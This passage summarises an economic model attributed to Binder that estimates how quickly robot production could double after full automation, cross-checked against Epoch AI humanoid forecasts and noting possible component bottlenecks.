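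Reinvesting more than 70 percent of output doesn't speed up the first doubling, because the industries that make machines can't expand any faster. Converting existing buildings and equipment saves a few months at most, because most of them are in use and many of the rest are things like houses, which are little help in making machines.

If robots cost $30,000 each and plants run day and night, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. As a rough check, Binder compares this with Epoch AI's work. If humanoid output rose from 200,000 a year to between 5 and 10 million a year in three years, and kept growing at the same pace for a fourth, there would be about 14 to 28 million humanoids. The two estimates agree well, but a shortage of one part, such as reducers, wouldn't show up in a breakdown of 71 broad industries, so the gear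 limit could still delay the first few million robots.

The start could also be slower because investors might hesitate and the first robot crews would still be learning to build factories. But Binder expects that by the time full automation is possible, the economy will already have shifted towards making machines, which would shorten the first doubling. He leaves both effects out of the model because they depend on how quickly AI spreads before then.
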